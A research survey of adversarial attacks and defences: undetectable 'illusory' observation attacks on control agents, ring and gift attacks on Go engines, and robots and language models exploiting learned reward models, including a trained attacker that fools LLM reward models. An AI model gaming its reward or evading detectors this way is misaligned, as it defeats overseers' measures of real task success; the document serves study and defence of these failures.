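Let τ be a sequence of observations and actions, ρ(τ) its probability without an attack, and ρ_ν(τ) its probability under an attack ν. An attack is *ε-illusory* if it lowers the victim's reward as far as possible while keeping

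Σ_τ ρ(τ) · log( ρ(τ) / ρ_ν(τ) ) ≤ ε

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If it is zero, the sequences have exactly the same statistics with and without the attack, so no test of what the victim sees and does can detect the attack better than guessing. The researchers call such an attack *perfect*.

In a small example, a game starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The victim sees the state and chooses one of two actions, earning 1 on average without an attack. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees A in two thirds of games, which gives the attack away. A perfect attack always shows B when the state is A, and shows A in half of the games that start in B. The victim then sees A in one third of games, as usual, and earns 1/6, so this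 attack does five sixths as much damage as always showing the wrong state.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained attacks on four simulated control tasks. Because the divergence is hard to compute there, they penalised each false observation for differing from what the physics would predict, given the previous false observation and the victim's action. The table compares these attacks with unrestricted ones that could change each observation by the same amount, showing the victim's reward and the share of the unrestricted attack's damage that the restricted attack still did.

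| Task | No attack | Unrestricted edits | Illusory edits | Damage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 500 | 9 | 11 | over 99% |
| Hopper (move a one-legged robot) | 958 | −762 | −261 | 71% |
| HalfCheetah (move a two-legged robot) | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 | 67% |
| Pendulum (hold a pendulum upright) | −189 | −1,387 | −980 | 66% |

An automatic detector caught the unrestricted attacks in at least 95% of episodes and the illusory ones in less than 4%, close to its false-alarm rate of 3%. With edits a quarter as large, the illusory attacks still did 55% to 99% of the damage.

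The researchers also built perfect attacks by hand. These show the victim a mirror image of the true starting state, such as a pole leaning left instead of right, and then simulate how that state would change in response to the victim's actions. The victim sees a completely consistent episode that isn't taking place. These attacks did 96% as much damage as the unrestricted attacks in CartPole, but only 16% as much in Hopper. They could also make larger edits than the unrestricted attacks and were not trained, so these percentages do not isolate the effect of requiring perfect consistency.

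The victim of a perfect attack may read every observation correctly, but it fails because the observations describe a different state from the one it is in. An agent that only acts can produce strange observations, but they have to come from the real state, so it could not do the damage that survives in these experiments. That damage also suggests that some of an editor's advantage does not depend on unusual inputs that a network misreads, because ordinary observations are enough when they come at the wrong time.

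### Comparing the losses

Each share below is the harm an attack adds under a constraint divided by the harm it adds without that constraint. For collisions, there is no figure without an attack, so the share is the collision rate under the constraint divided by the rate without the constraint.

| Constraint | Measure of harm | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Limits from the dataset | Forecast error in left turns | 75% |
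| Vehicle model | Forecast error in left turns | 23% |
| Vehicle model, later path near the original | Forecast error in left turns | 3%, or 12% with the stronger attack |
| Vehicle model | Collision courses in left turns | 98% |
| One path for three seconds of forecasts | Forecast error on one dataset | 59% |
| Observations nearly consistent with the dynamics | Lost reward in four control tasks | 66% to over 99% |

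The four left-turn results use the same victim, scenes and limit on past positions. The three-second result compares two attacks that must both stay within limits on speed and acceleration, so it measures what an attacker loses by having to keep up a deception, not by having to drive instead of editing the input. The two attacks compared on the control tasks have the same victims and the same size of edit, but both edit the input.

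The best available estimate is therefore that an attacker who has to drive, instead of editing the network's input, keeps about a quarter of the added forecast error. This estimate comes from one network and one manoeuvre, and a better search could raise it, as happened when Cao and colleagues replaced the older search. Limiting the attacker to drivable paths is a case of exclusion, but it removed far more of the forecast error than of the collisions.

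These experiments also require the attacker's past positions to stay within about a metre of an ordinary path, a limit that the dynamics do not impose. This keeps the attack inconspicuous and the car in its lane. A real driver could brake for no reason, weave or cross into another lane. The adversarial robots did best by lying on the floor in full view. The attacker's measured losses apply to small, disguised attacks, and might overstate how well dynamics protect a network from an agent that doesn't need to look normal.

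## Whether training removes the reachable fooling states

KataGo had never trained against the cyclic attack when it first lost to it. If the attack exploited a single gap in that training, a few examples of ring-shaped groups that are bound to be captured might be enough to close it. But an opponent might be able to reach many different positions that fool the network, and training might remove only some of them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. They expected Go to be an easy case because the engines already play far better than people and an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves.

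### Three meanings of robustness

Tseng and colleagues use three definitions. Under one of them, an engine is *human-robust* if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its moves and reliably do much better. An all-knowing observer picks the moment, but the person has no hindsight and must choose the better moves on purpose. This definition separates blunders from losses to an opponent who plays better.

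*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without using more computation per move than the victim. Nobody can measure it exactly, because there might be a way to train the adversary with less computation. A successful attack therefore gives only an upper limit. For a 50% win rate, training-compute robustness is at most the computation used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim would win half of its games against it.

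*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim searches more. As a baseline, the researchers had each victim play a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search. A victim lacks this kind of robustness if it needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy.

### Training on hand-made rings

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, started the first defence in December 2022 by having 0.08% of self-play games begin from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Online players then found other rings that fooled the engine. As he added these, the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

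Wang and colleagues ran the first test, on a KataGo network from May 2023. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that this network beat the original adversary in 94% of 2,000 games, even without search. The researchers then trained the adversary further against this network. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but it built the ring near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

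Later networks had more than twice as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against one from December 2023, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu then added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, and the adversary won only 3% of games against a network from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. It built larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from an earlier adversary and needed only 293 more GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), less than 1% of the computation used to train that network.

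They also found an attack that doesn't use rings, the *gift attack*. It depends on the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo plays a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier position, so it has to play elsewhere. The adversary can then save a group that had been dead.

*Positional adversarial training*, another FAR AI page, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones on move 206, when doing so was still harmless. The same kind of gift revived a dead group on move 344, and another on move 366 made KataGo lose the game by 10.5 points. KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing.

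The gift adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider the engine superhuman. The adversary did much worse when KataGo searched more. After Wu added positions from its games to the training, it won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the weakness was probably not a side effect of training on rings.

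### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, which didn't depend on people collecting positions, Tseng and colleagues started from the KataGo network that had lost to the original cyclic adversary. They trained it with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. When the network's results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary further until it won again or reached a limit on computation. They repeated this for nine rounds.

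At 256 visits, each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with, but rarely all of them. With at least 16 visits, it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. But the ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine adversaries captured rings, and they differed mainly in the group they built inside the ring. The second adversary made this group very large, the seventh and eighth used positions in which the players could capture single stones back and forth, and the ninth made a small diamond. The victims did not generalise from one of these rings to the others, whereas a person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all, usually by capturing the inside group before the ring runs out of liberties.

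The researchers also trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings, and it found rings on its own. It leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture and leads the victim to build a ring with gaps that are normally safe. It then threatens to cut through one of the gaps. The victim fills the gap instead of capturing stones, and loses the whole ring on the next move.

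This adversary trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another fresh adversary, which passes for its first few moves, won 91% and 5% of games at the same visit counts. Neither improved much with further training. But the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high visits, so a stalled attack is weak evidence that a victim is safe.

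The defence also seems to have made the engine weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the network from before the nine rounds won 66% of its games against the final victim.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo and the other engines then known to be vulnerable probably all used *convolutional* networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points of the board. As the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a *vision transformer*, in which a single layer can combine information from anywhere on the board. It learned only from games against itself. At 32,768 visits it played about as well as the best professionals, and at 65,536 it won two of three games against professionals.

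Without retraining, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at that setting. The transformer misjudges rings even on 11-by-11 boards, so a ring fits on a smaller board than any on which the original adversary won.

In the professional game that the transformer lost, it fell behind in a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger, according to FAR AI. The opening had troubled earlier engines too, and KataGo's developers had trained the engine on hand-made positions to correct that weakness. In the forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the team behind the cyclic attack says that players can no longer use the opening to beat KataGo consistently. Training on examples can therefore fix some weaknesses.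 The flying dagger may have been easier to fix because it is a fairly specific sequence of moves in one corner, while an opponent can build a ring in a huge number of ways.

### What the defences achieved

The table gives the main results. An adversary's share of computation includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Victim | Visits | Adversary | Share of victim's computation | Adversary's wins |
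|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger rings | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth adversary | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Fresh | 5% | 81% |
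| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Fresh | 5% | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% |

None of the defended engines is human-robust, because an amateur could avoid the fatal mistakes almost every time. The engines also lack inference-compute robustness, since an engine needs more search to beat the adversaries that still win at high visits than to beat itself. Extra search helps much more against the gift adversary and the fresh adversary. The transformer is an exception on training computation. It had far less training than KataGo, and the adversary that beat it used more than four times as much computation in total as the transformer did.

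Every defence lost to a new adversary, but the defences did make attacks less effective. At 65,536 visits, the most successful adversary against each defended KataGo network won between 35% and 56% of games, while the original adversary won 72% against the undefended engine even at 10 million visits. The 35% is for the adversary with larger rings, which also played the December 2023 network and did better than the adversary trained against that network. Stopping a known attack also takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think it may be possible to defend an engine fully by training it against enough attacks.

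That ratio overstates the defender's advantage. The defender can train against an attack only after someone has found it, and in this scheme the defender also has to do the work of finding it. An attacker needs only one attack that the defender has missed. More efficient methods of finding attacks would let a defender run many more rounds, as the researchers hope, but attackers could use the same methods.

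Whether attacks now need more computation depends on the attack and on how much of its training one counts. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the work, states that the new attacks needed more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. This is true of the adversary that builds larger rings if one includes the training it inherited, which brings its total to 3,671 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary. But an attacker who already has the adversary it was trained from needs only the last 293 GPU-days. At low visits, the final victim of the nine rounds was no harder to attack than the undefended engine. The fresh adversary won over 60% of games against it at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended engine.

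The defences also made attacks harder for a person. Pelrine had beaten the undefended KataGo at 100,000 visits. Against the December 2023 network, he failed more than 20 times with one of the new cyclic attacks before he won at 512 visits. With larger rings, he won at 4,096 visits after two failures. His gift attack worked only when the engine used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512 visits.

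### Why rings fool the networks

Wu offers an explanation in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In a convolutional network, information about a large group has to travel from point to point over many layers. The network could count a group's liberties by having each stone add its own liberties to the total from the stones on one side and pass the result to the other side. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the same liberties can be counted again as the total goes round. For example, a ring with six liberties would seem to have 18 if the total went round three times.

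A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the network would gain little in self-play from learning this more complicated method. He also found that the error disappeared when he broke the ring but left the group inside it surrounded. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but had no direct evidence from inside the network.

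In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, Wu suggests looking at *eyes* rather than liberties. Eyes are enclosed empty spaces, and a group with two of them is alive. If the network counts part of an eye again each time a message goes round the ring, it would rate the ring as completely safe. Counting too many liberties would have a less consistent effect, because a group with many liberties can still be dead.

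The transformer's results show that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network, since a transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. But the architecture may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a small convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played against the original cyclic adversary, starting 30 times from each of 24 positions with rings taken from that adversary's games against KataGo. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. The mixed network's error in judging which stones would survive was also less than half as large.

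Ju and colleagues did not train an adversary against the mixed network, so this result doesn't show that it would resist a new attack. The original adversary also did badly against KataGo after Wu's training on rings, until researchers trained the adversary further. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked had no convolutional layers in its main body, so their attack doesn't rule out a benefit from combining convolutional and transformer layers.

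Another explanation is that self-play causes the weakness, because an engine that faces only copies of itself rarely sees strategies it would not use. However, both networks in the study by Ju and colleagues learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The convolutional one still lost most games that began with a ring. It may have lost some of them for other reasons, because it was small, but the result suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness either. Large rings are also rare in games between people.

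The original network may have failed because it had trained on too few examples of rings. Within two months of the first training on rings, Wu saw a dramatic change in how KataGo evaluated many such positions, though it learned some kinds more slowly than others. But the victims in the nine rounds played 18% of their games against adversaries that built rings, and they still lost to slightly different rings. Each adversary kept using much the same kind of ring, so the victims trained on many examples with little variety at any one time.

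Throughout the nine rounds of training, later victims could still beat the earlier adversaries. Keeping all the earlier games in the training data probably helped. One commenter in the forum discussion had predicted that the engine would learn to defend against rings in one corner, then lose that defence once the adversary moved to another corner. Instead, the victims accumulated defences against particular rings, but they did not learn a rule that covered new ones.

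The most likely explanation is that networks learn a shortcut that works for almost all ordinary groups, and that training on a few kinds of ring corrects it only for similar rings. Convolutional networks may learn such a shortcut more easily, but other kinds of network learn one too.

KataGo has changed since these tests. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a download page, warned in April 2025 that a very small network might be even weaker than Go networks already are with very large groups and races to capture. KataGo has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that uses them to analyse games, reports that they play better and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights with the same amount of search. Better play in ordinary games doesn't show how these networks would do against a newly trained adversary, and the earlier transformer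 was also strong in ordinary games.

### Training against many opponents or towards an equilibrium

If self-play leaves weaknesses because it offers too little variety, training against many different opponents might remove them. Czempin and Gleave tried this in Laser Tag and Simple Push, the two small games in which they had attacked agents trained by self-play. They trained one agent against a population of opponents that started from different random weights and were each learning to beat it. They then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it.

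In Laser Tag, agents trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents. Adversaries generally took longer to find a winning strategy when the population was larger, though the results were noisy. In Simple Push, new adversaries did no better than opponents trained by ordinary self-play, and having more than two opponents made no significant difference. Every opponent trains for as many steps as the agent, so training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as many steps as training the agent alone.

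Some other methods aim directly for an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy from an exact equilibrium has an exploitability of zero. An opponent might still lead the policy into positions that its network misjudges, but could not profit from this on average.

Trained agents often end up far from an equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers froze the best agent from each of several two-player training methods and trained a new opponent against each one. Every new opponent eventually won more than half of its games. The new opponents won 91% to 96% of games against agents trained by simply having both players learn at the same time, each with its own copy of a standard algorithm.

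In the card game Liar's Poker, self-play worked better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested versions of the agent Solly from different stages of its self-play training. New opponents trained against a very early version earned about 1 point per round, and they earned less and less against later versions. However, these opponents were small networks, so a stronger attacker might have found more weaknesses.

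*PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent for competitive Pokémon battles, in which both players choose their actions at the same time. It uses counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that repeatedly adjusts each player's mix of actions towards an equilibrium. The researchers calculated how much an opponent who knew the agent's strategy could gain at each decision, with payoffs ranging from −1 to 1. The gain was 0.0004 when the agent sampled from its full mix of actions, but 0.117 when it always played its most likely action. A version with a more ordinary tree search did equally well against a fixed set of opponents, but informed opponents could exploit it however it chose among its actions.

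This calculation uses the agent's own estimates of each outcome's value. If its network overrates a position, the agent finds an equilibrium for a game with the wrong payoffs, and the calculated gain can still be close to zero. A Go engine that judged a doomed ring of stones safe could do well on the same measure and still lose the ring.

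## Agents that fool the learned reward they are trained on

In the games and driving experiments, an attacker misled someone else's network. A robot that trains on a learned reward has no attacker, but its own actions produce the pictures that the reward network scores. If the robot can reach a state that the network wrongly scores high, trial and error may take it there, even if the robot doesn't know that the score is wrong. Whether an agent that did know would still go there is a separate question.

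### Success classifiers and the states that fool them

It is hard to program a reward for a robot that works from camera images, because the program has to recognise success in a picture. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that a cleaning robot never gets direct feedback from the world on whether a room is clean. A common solution is to collect pictures of the finished task and train a *success classifier* to tell them apart from other pictures. The robot's reward is then the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success.

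Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe how a robot can learn to fool the classifier that rewards it. The robot tries many movements, and training favours those that lead to high scores. Some movements lead to states unlike any in the classifier's training data, where its output is unreliable. If the classifier wrongly gives one of these states a high probability of success, the robot can get as much reward there as by doing the task, so it learns to return to that state. They argue that a fixed classifier is safe only if its training data include failures from the entire state space.

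The standard remedy comes from Fu and colleagues, and Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) include it in *SERL*, a software package for training physical robots. Every state the robot visits goes into the classifier's training data with the label "failure", and the classifier trains again after each round. This also labels real successes as failures, but it hurts them less than false ones. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of the user's success pictures and the robot's visited states. An ideal classifier then gives a state the probability

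p / (p + q)

where p is the state's share of the success pictures and q its share of the robot's visits. A false success that never appears among the user's pictures has p = 0, so its score drops to zero once the robot has visited it. A real success that is equally common in both sets keeps a score of 0.5. (The version by Fu and colleagues also takes into account how likely the policy was to choose each action.)

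The classifier therefore has to be right only about states the robot reaches, not about every possible picture. But it can't tell a false success from a real one when both produce the same picture.

Singh and colleagues added a second remedy, in which the robot occasionally shows a person the recent state with the highest score and asks whether it is a success. They chose the highest-scoring states because only a state the classifier rates as a success can be a false success. They tested both remedies on a physical robot arm, with 80 success pictures per task and 25 to 75 questions. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

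| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Visited states as failures | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The robot could have got the zeros in the first column without finding false successes. In a simulated door-opening task, training failed in all but one run with the fixed classifier, and it failed just as often with a reward that was always correct and given only for real success. A robot that almost never succeeds by chance has little to learn from, so part of the improvement may come from a reward that guides it better.

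### Opening the wrong drawer

Newer reward models are meant to work for many tasks without separate training for each one. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and an instruction, the model estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that the robot has succeeded. To make the scores depend on the instruction, they also paired recordings with instructions for other tasks and trained the model to predict no progress for those pairs.

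Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a similar model that scores a video from 1 to 5. On three simulated tasks, reward models that scored held-out recordings more accurately also produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that one can choose a reward model by measuring its average accuracy before training a robot on it.

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows, however, that a high average can hide a specific failure. In its main task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The top drawer starts partly open, and a run counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the top drawer more than 20 mm further. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations, with no learned reward. The researchers then trained it for 5,040 attempts, with a reward at the end of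 each, and tested it from 512 starting conditions. Before this training, 17.2% of runs succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-drawer failures. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's probability of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
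| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs trained on Robometer's probability of success increased wrong-drawer failures, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. Training on the true result used the same robot, cabinet and method, so the difference in these failures must come from the reward. Someone who tracked only the success rate would conclude that training on Robometer had worked.

To find the error, Luo and colleagues scored the same recordings again with different instructions. With an instruction to pick up a cup, average scores fell below 0.02, so Robometer does use the instruction. But with an instruction to open the top drawer, runs that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while runs that opened the top one averaged only 0.60. Robometer detects that a drawer was opened, but not whether it was the drawer the instruction specified. The mismatched pairs in its training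 data probably didn't train it to make this distinction, because a recording of a different task usually looks different in other ways too.

Robometer still looks accurate on average. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy's runs, it ranks the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, the figure is only 54%, little better than chance. The average stays high because these make up only 72 of the 424 failures, and Robometer ranks the success higher 91% of the time against the other 352.

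The trained policies also ran on a physical arm with a cabinet of the same size, without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the true result. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true result.

An ordinary input is enough to cause this false activation. A person would see at once that the wrong drawer was open, and the initial policy reached this state in about one run in seven.

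### Which outcomes training makes more common

Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, so that the agent doesn't lose what it already does well. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy's runs and the initial policy's runs. The best policy then has a simple form:

π(τ) = π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

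Here τ is a complete run, r(τ) is its reward, π₀(τ) and π(τ) are its probabilities under the initial and new policies, and Z is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

In the drawer task, for example, Robometer's scores on the initial policy's runs averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. For simplicity, the calculation below gives every run the average score of its type. It uses β = 0.5.

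| Outcome | Initial share | Score | e^(score/β) | Share × e^(score/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.61 | 29% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 48% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though successes score slightly higher, because both replace the many runs that achieve little. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all runs. The measured shares after training were 27% and 25%, close to those in the example, though β = 0.5 is an arbitrary choice. Luo and colleagues used the scores of individual runs to predict more carefully that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight training runs.

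The formula multiplies the initial probabilities, so a run that the initial policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. For rare outcomes, the protection depends on β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an outcome's probability can grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, that factor is about 7, so an outcome that occurs once in a million runs would stay below 8 in a million. With β = 0.05, the factor is 485 million, which is no real protection. But training can reinforce an outcome only after the robot has come across it, and at the initial rate, 5,040 attempts have about a 0.5% chance of including a one-in-a-million outcome.

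In this model, training can reach only part of what the environment allows, because the robot's initial habits rule out the rest. The formula is an approximation for the drawer experiment, since training the whole policy also creates new behaviour. That may be one reason wrong-drawer failures rose more than Luo and colleagues predicted. With enough training, small changes in behaviour could add up and lead the robot to states its initial policy would never have reached.

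In another version of the experiment, the robot couldn't create new behaviour. The researchers froze the policy and trained only a small component that picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences, each of which makes the policy move in a particular way. The formula then gives the best choice exactly, apart from errors in estimating the scores. In two training runs with strong optimisation, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 in one and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell from 12 and 10 to 4 in each. The highest-scoring noise sequences opened the wrong drawer, and strong optimisation concentrated on them. Gentle optimisation can therefore increase both successes and false successes, while stronger optimisation of the same reward can replace successes with false ones.

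### Two cubes in different places

Luo and colleagues tested the formula on a second task and made their predictions before training. The robot has to place a bright red cube, the target, on a wooden block. Another cube, the decoy, stands nearby. The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly picks a cube by position rather than by colour. Robometer gives higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that is. The researchers trained the robot on Robometer with three arrangements:

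| Arrangement | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy in second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy in first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, decoy near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Since the policy chooses by position, learning to stack from one position means giving up stacks from the other. A decoy stack therefore competes with a target stack, whereas a run on the drawer task competes with all the other runs. In the first arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55, so training favoured the decoy. Swapping the two cubes put the target in the position that Robometer scored higher, and the success rate rose to 88%. In the third arrangement, stacks of the blue decoy scored below 0.2. The policy chooses the same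 position for both decoy colours, and the first position, which held the target, now scored higher on average, so success rose to 84%.

In all three arrangements the robot could stack the decoy, and it did so in about a fifth of its runs before training. The positions of the cubes determined whether this false success scored higher than the real one. In the second arrangement, doing the task was also the easiest way to raise the score, which resembles protection by coupling. This protection is fragile, because swapping two cubes removes it.

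The same comparison can serve as a test before training. Researchers run the initial policy, label its failures, and check whether the false successes score higher on average than the outcomes they would replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine studies by Luo and colleagues, who made seven of the predictions before training. It needed only 120 to 512 runs of the initial policy. However, the studies cover just two tasks, and someone has to know what kind of false success to look for. The test also misses any false success that doesn't appear in those runs but emerges later in training.

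### Scoring the run with the wrong object put back

On both tasks, the false successes score highly because the robot moves an object that the instruction doesn't name. Luo and colleagues removed this source of reward without changing Robometer. After each simulated run, they regenerated the pictures with every unnamed object in its starting position and had Robometer score them. If the robot had opened the top drawer, the new pictures showed the same arm movements, but the drawer didn't move. The researchers who masked the victims in the robot games similarly hid one body's movements from a network.

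The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true result. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the cube arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

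As a control, the researchers regenerated the pictures without moving anything back, and the robot again learned to produce false successes. They also tried withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, this reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly all the initial policy's successful runs also nudged another drawer.

The method needs a simulator during training and a list of the objects that matter. It would not correct an error about the named object itself, such as when the middle drawer only looks open from the camera's position. A more general remedy is to train a classifier on the robot's own failures, as in earlier work on success classifiers. Luo and colleagues did this with 384 labelled runs, many of them from policies trained on learned rewards. Training a different initial policy on this classifier raised success by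 15.8 points and did not increase wrong-drawer failures.

### A reward that rises while the task stays unsolved

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a general vision-language model, without extra training on robot videos, to judge whether a simulated arm had completed a nut-assembly task. Over five training runs, the model's reward rose but the arm never completed the task, whereas the robot in the main drawer experiment at least got better at its task.

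The model often classified a task as successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the object. On another task, in which the arm has to put a can in its place, the model classified 26% of unfinished clips as successes. The reward is either 0 or 1, so if the arm already receives 1 for lifting the object, finishing the task doesn't increase the reward.

The researchers repaired the reward by changing the instruction. They gave a second vision-language model a few demonstrations and examples of the first model's mistakes, and used it to generate a new wording. They kept the wording if it improved judgements on the demonstrations, and repeated the process for 100 steps. Avoiding false successes had 100 times as much weight as recognising real ones. For the can task, the share of unfinished clips classified as successes fell from 26% to zero, but the share of real successes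 classified correctly also fell, from 100% to 69%. Some of the final wordings were odd, such as one that described a blue stick as red, but they suited the way the model interpreted the pictures.

Robots learned better from the repaired rewards, but on some tasks they still did not learn as well as from true rewards. A physical arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well with the repaired reward as with a hand-written test of success. But the researchers measured false successes only on demonstrations, most of which show a competent robot at some stage of the task. A robot in training also reaches states that are not in any demonstration, and the new wording could still fail there. Adding the states the robot visits to the training data, as in the work on success classifiers, addresses this problem more directly.

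### Text, where acting amounts to editing

A robot has to move objects to change a picture, but a language model trained on a reward model's score of its text can directly write all of the reward model's input except the user's prompt. At each step, the language model chooses a *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the environment adds it to the text that the reward model scores.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Language models normally give every possible next token some probability, however small, so they can reach every response up to the length limit, including any that fool the reward model.

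Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write such responses. For a prompt x and a response y, the attacker's reward was

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and T(x) is the average R₁ score of ordinary responses to the prompt. A response with an R₁ score below T(x) always received a lower reward than one with a score above it. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker looked mainly for responses that the second model scored very low but the first still scored above average.

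They compared this attack with ordinary training on the R₁ score alone, run for three times the duration that gave the best results. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred its response to one that human judges considered better. The judges assessed 50 examples per method.

| Reward model under attack | Ordinary training | Dedicated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 100% |
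| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% |

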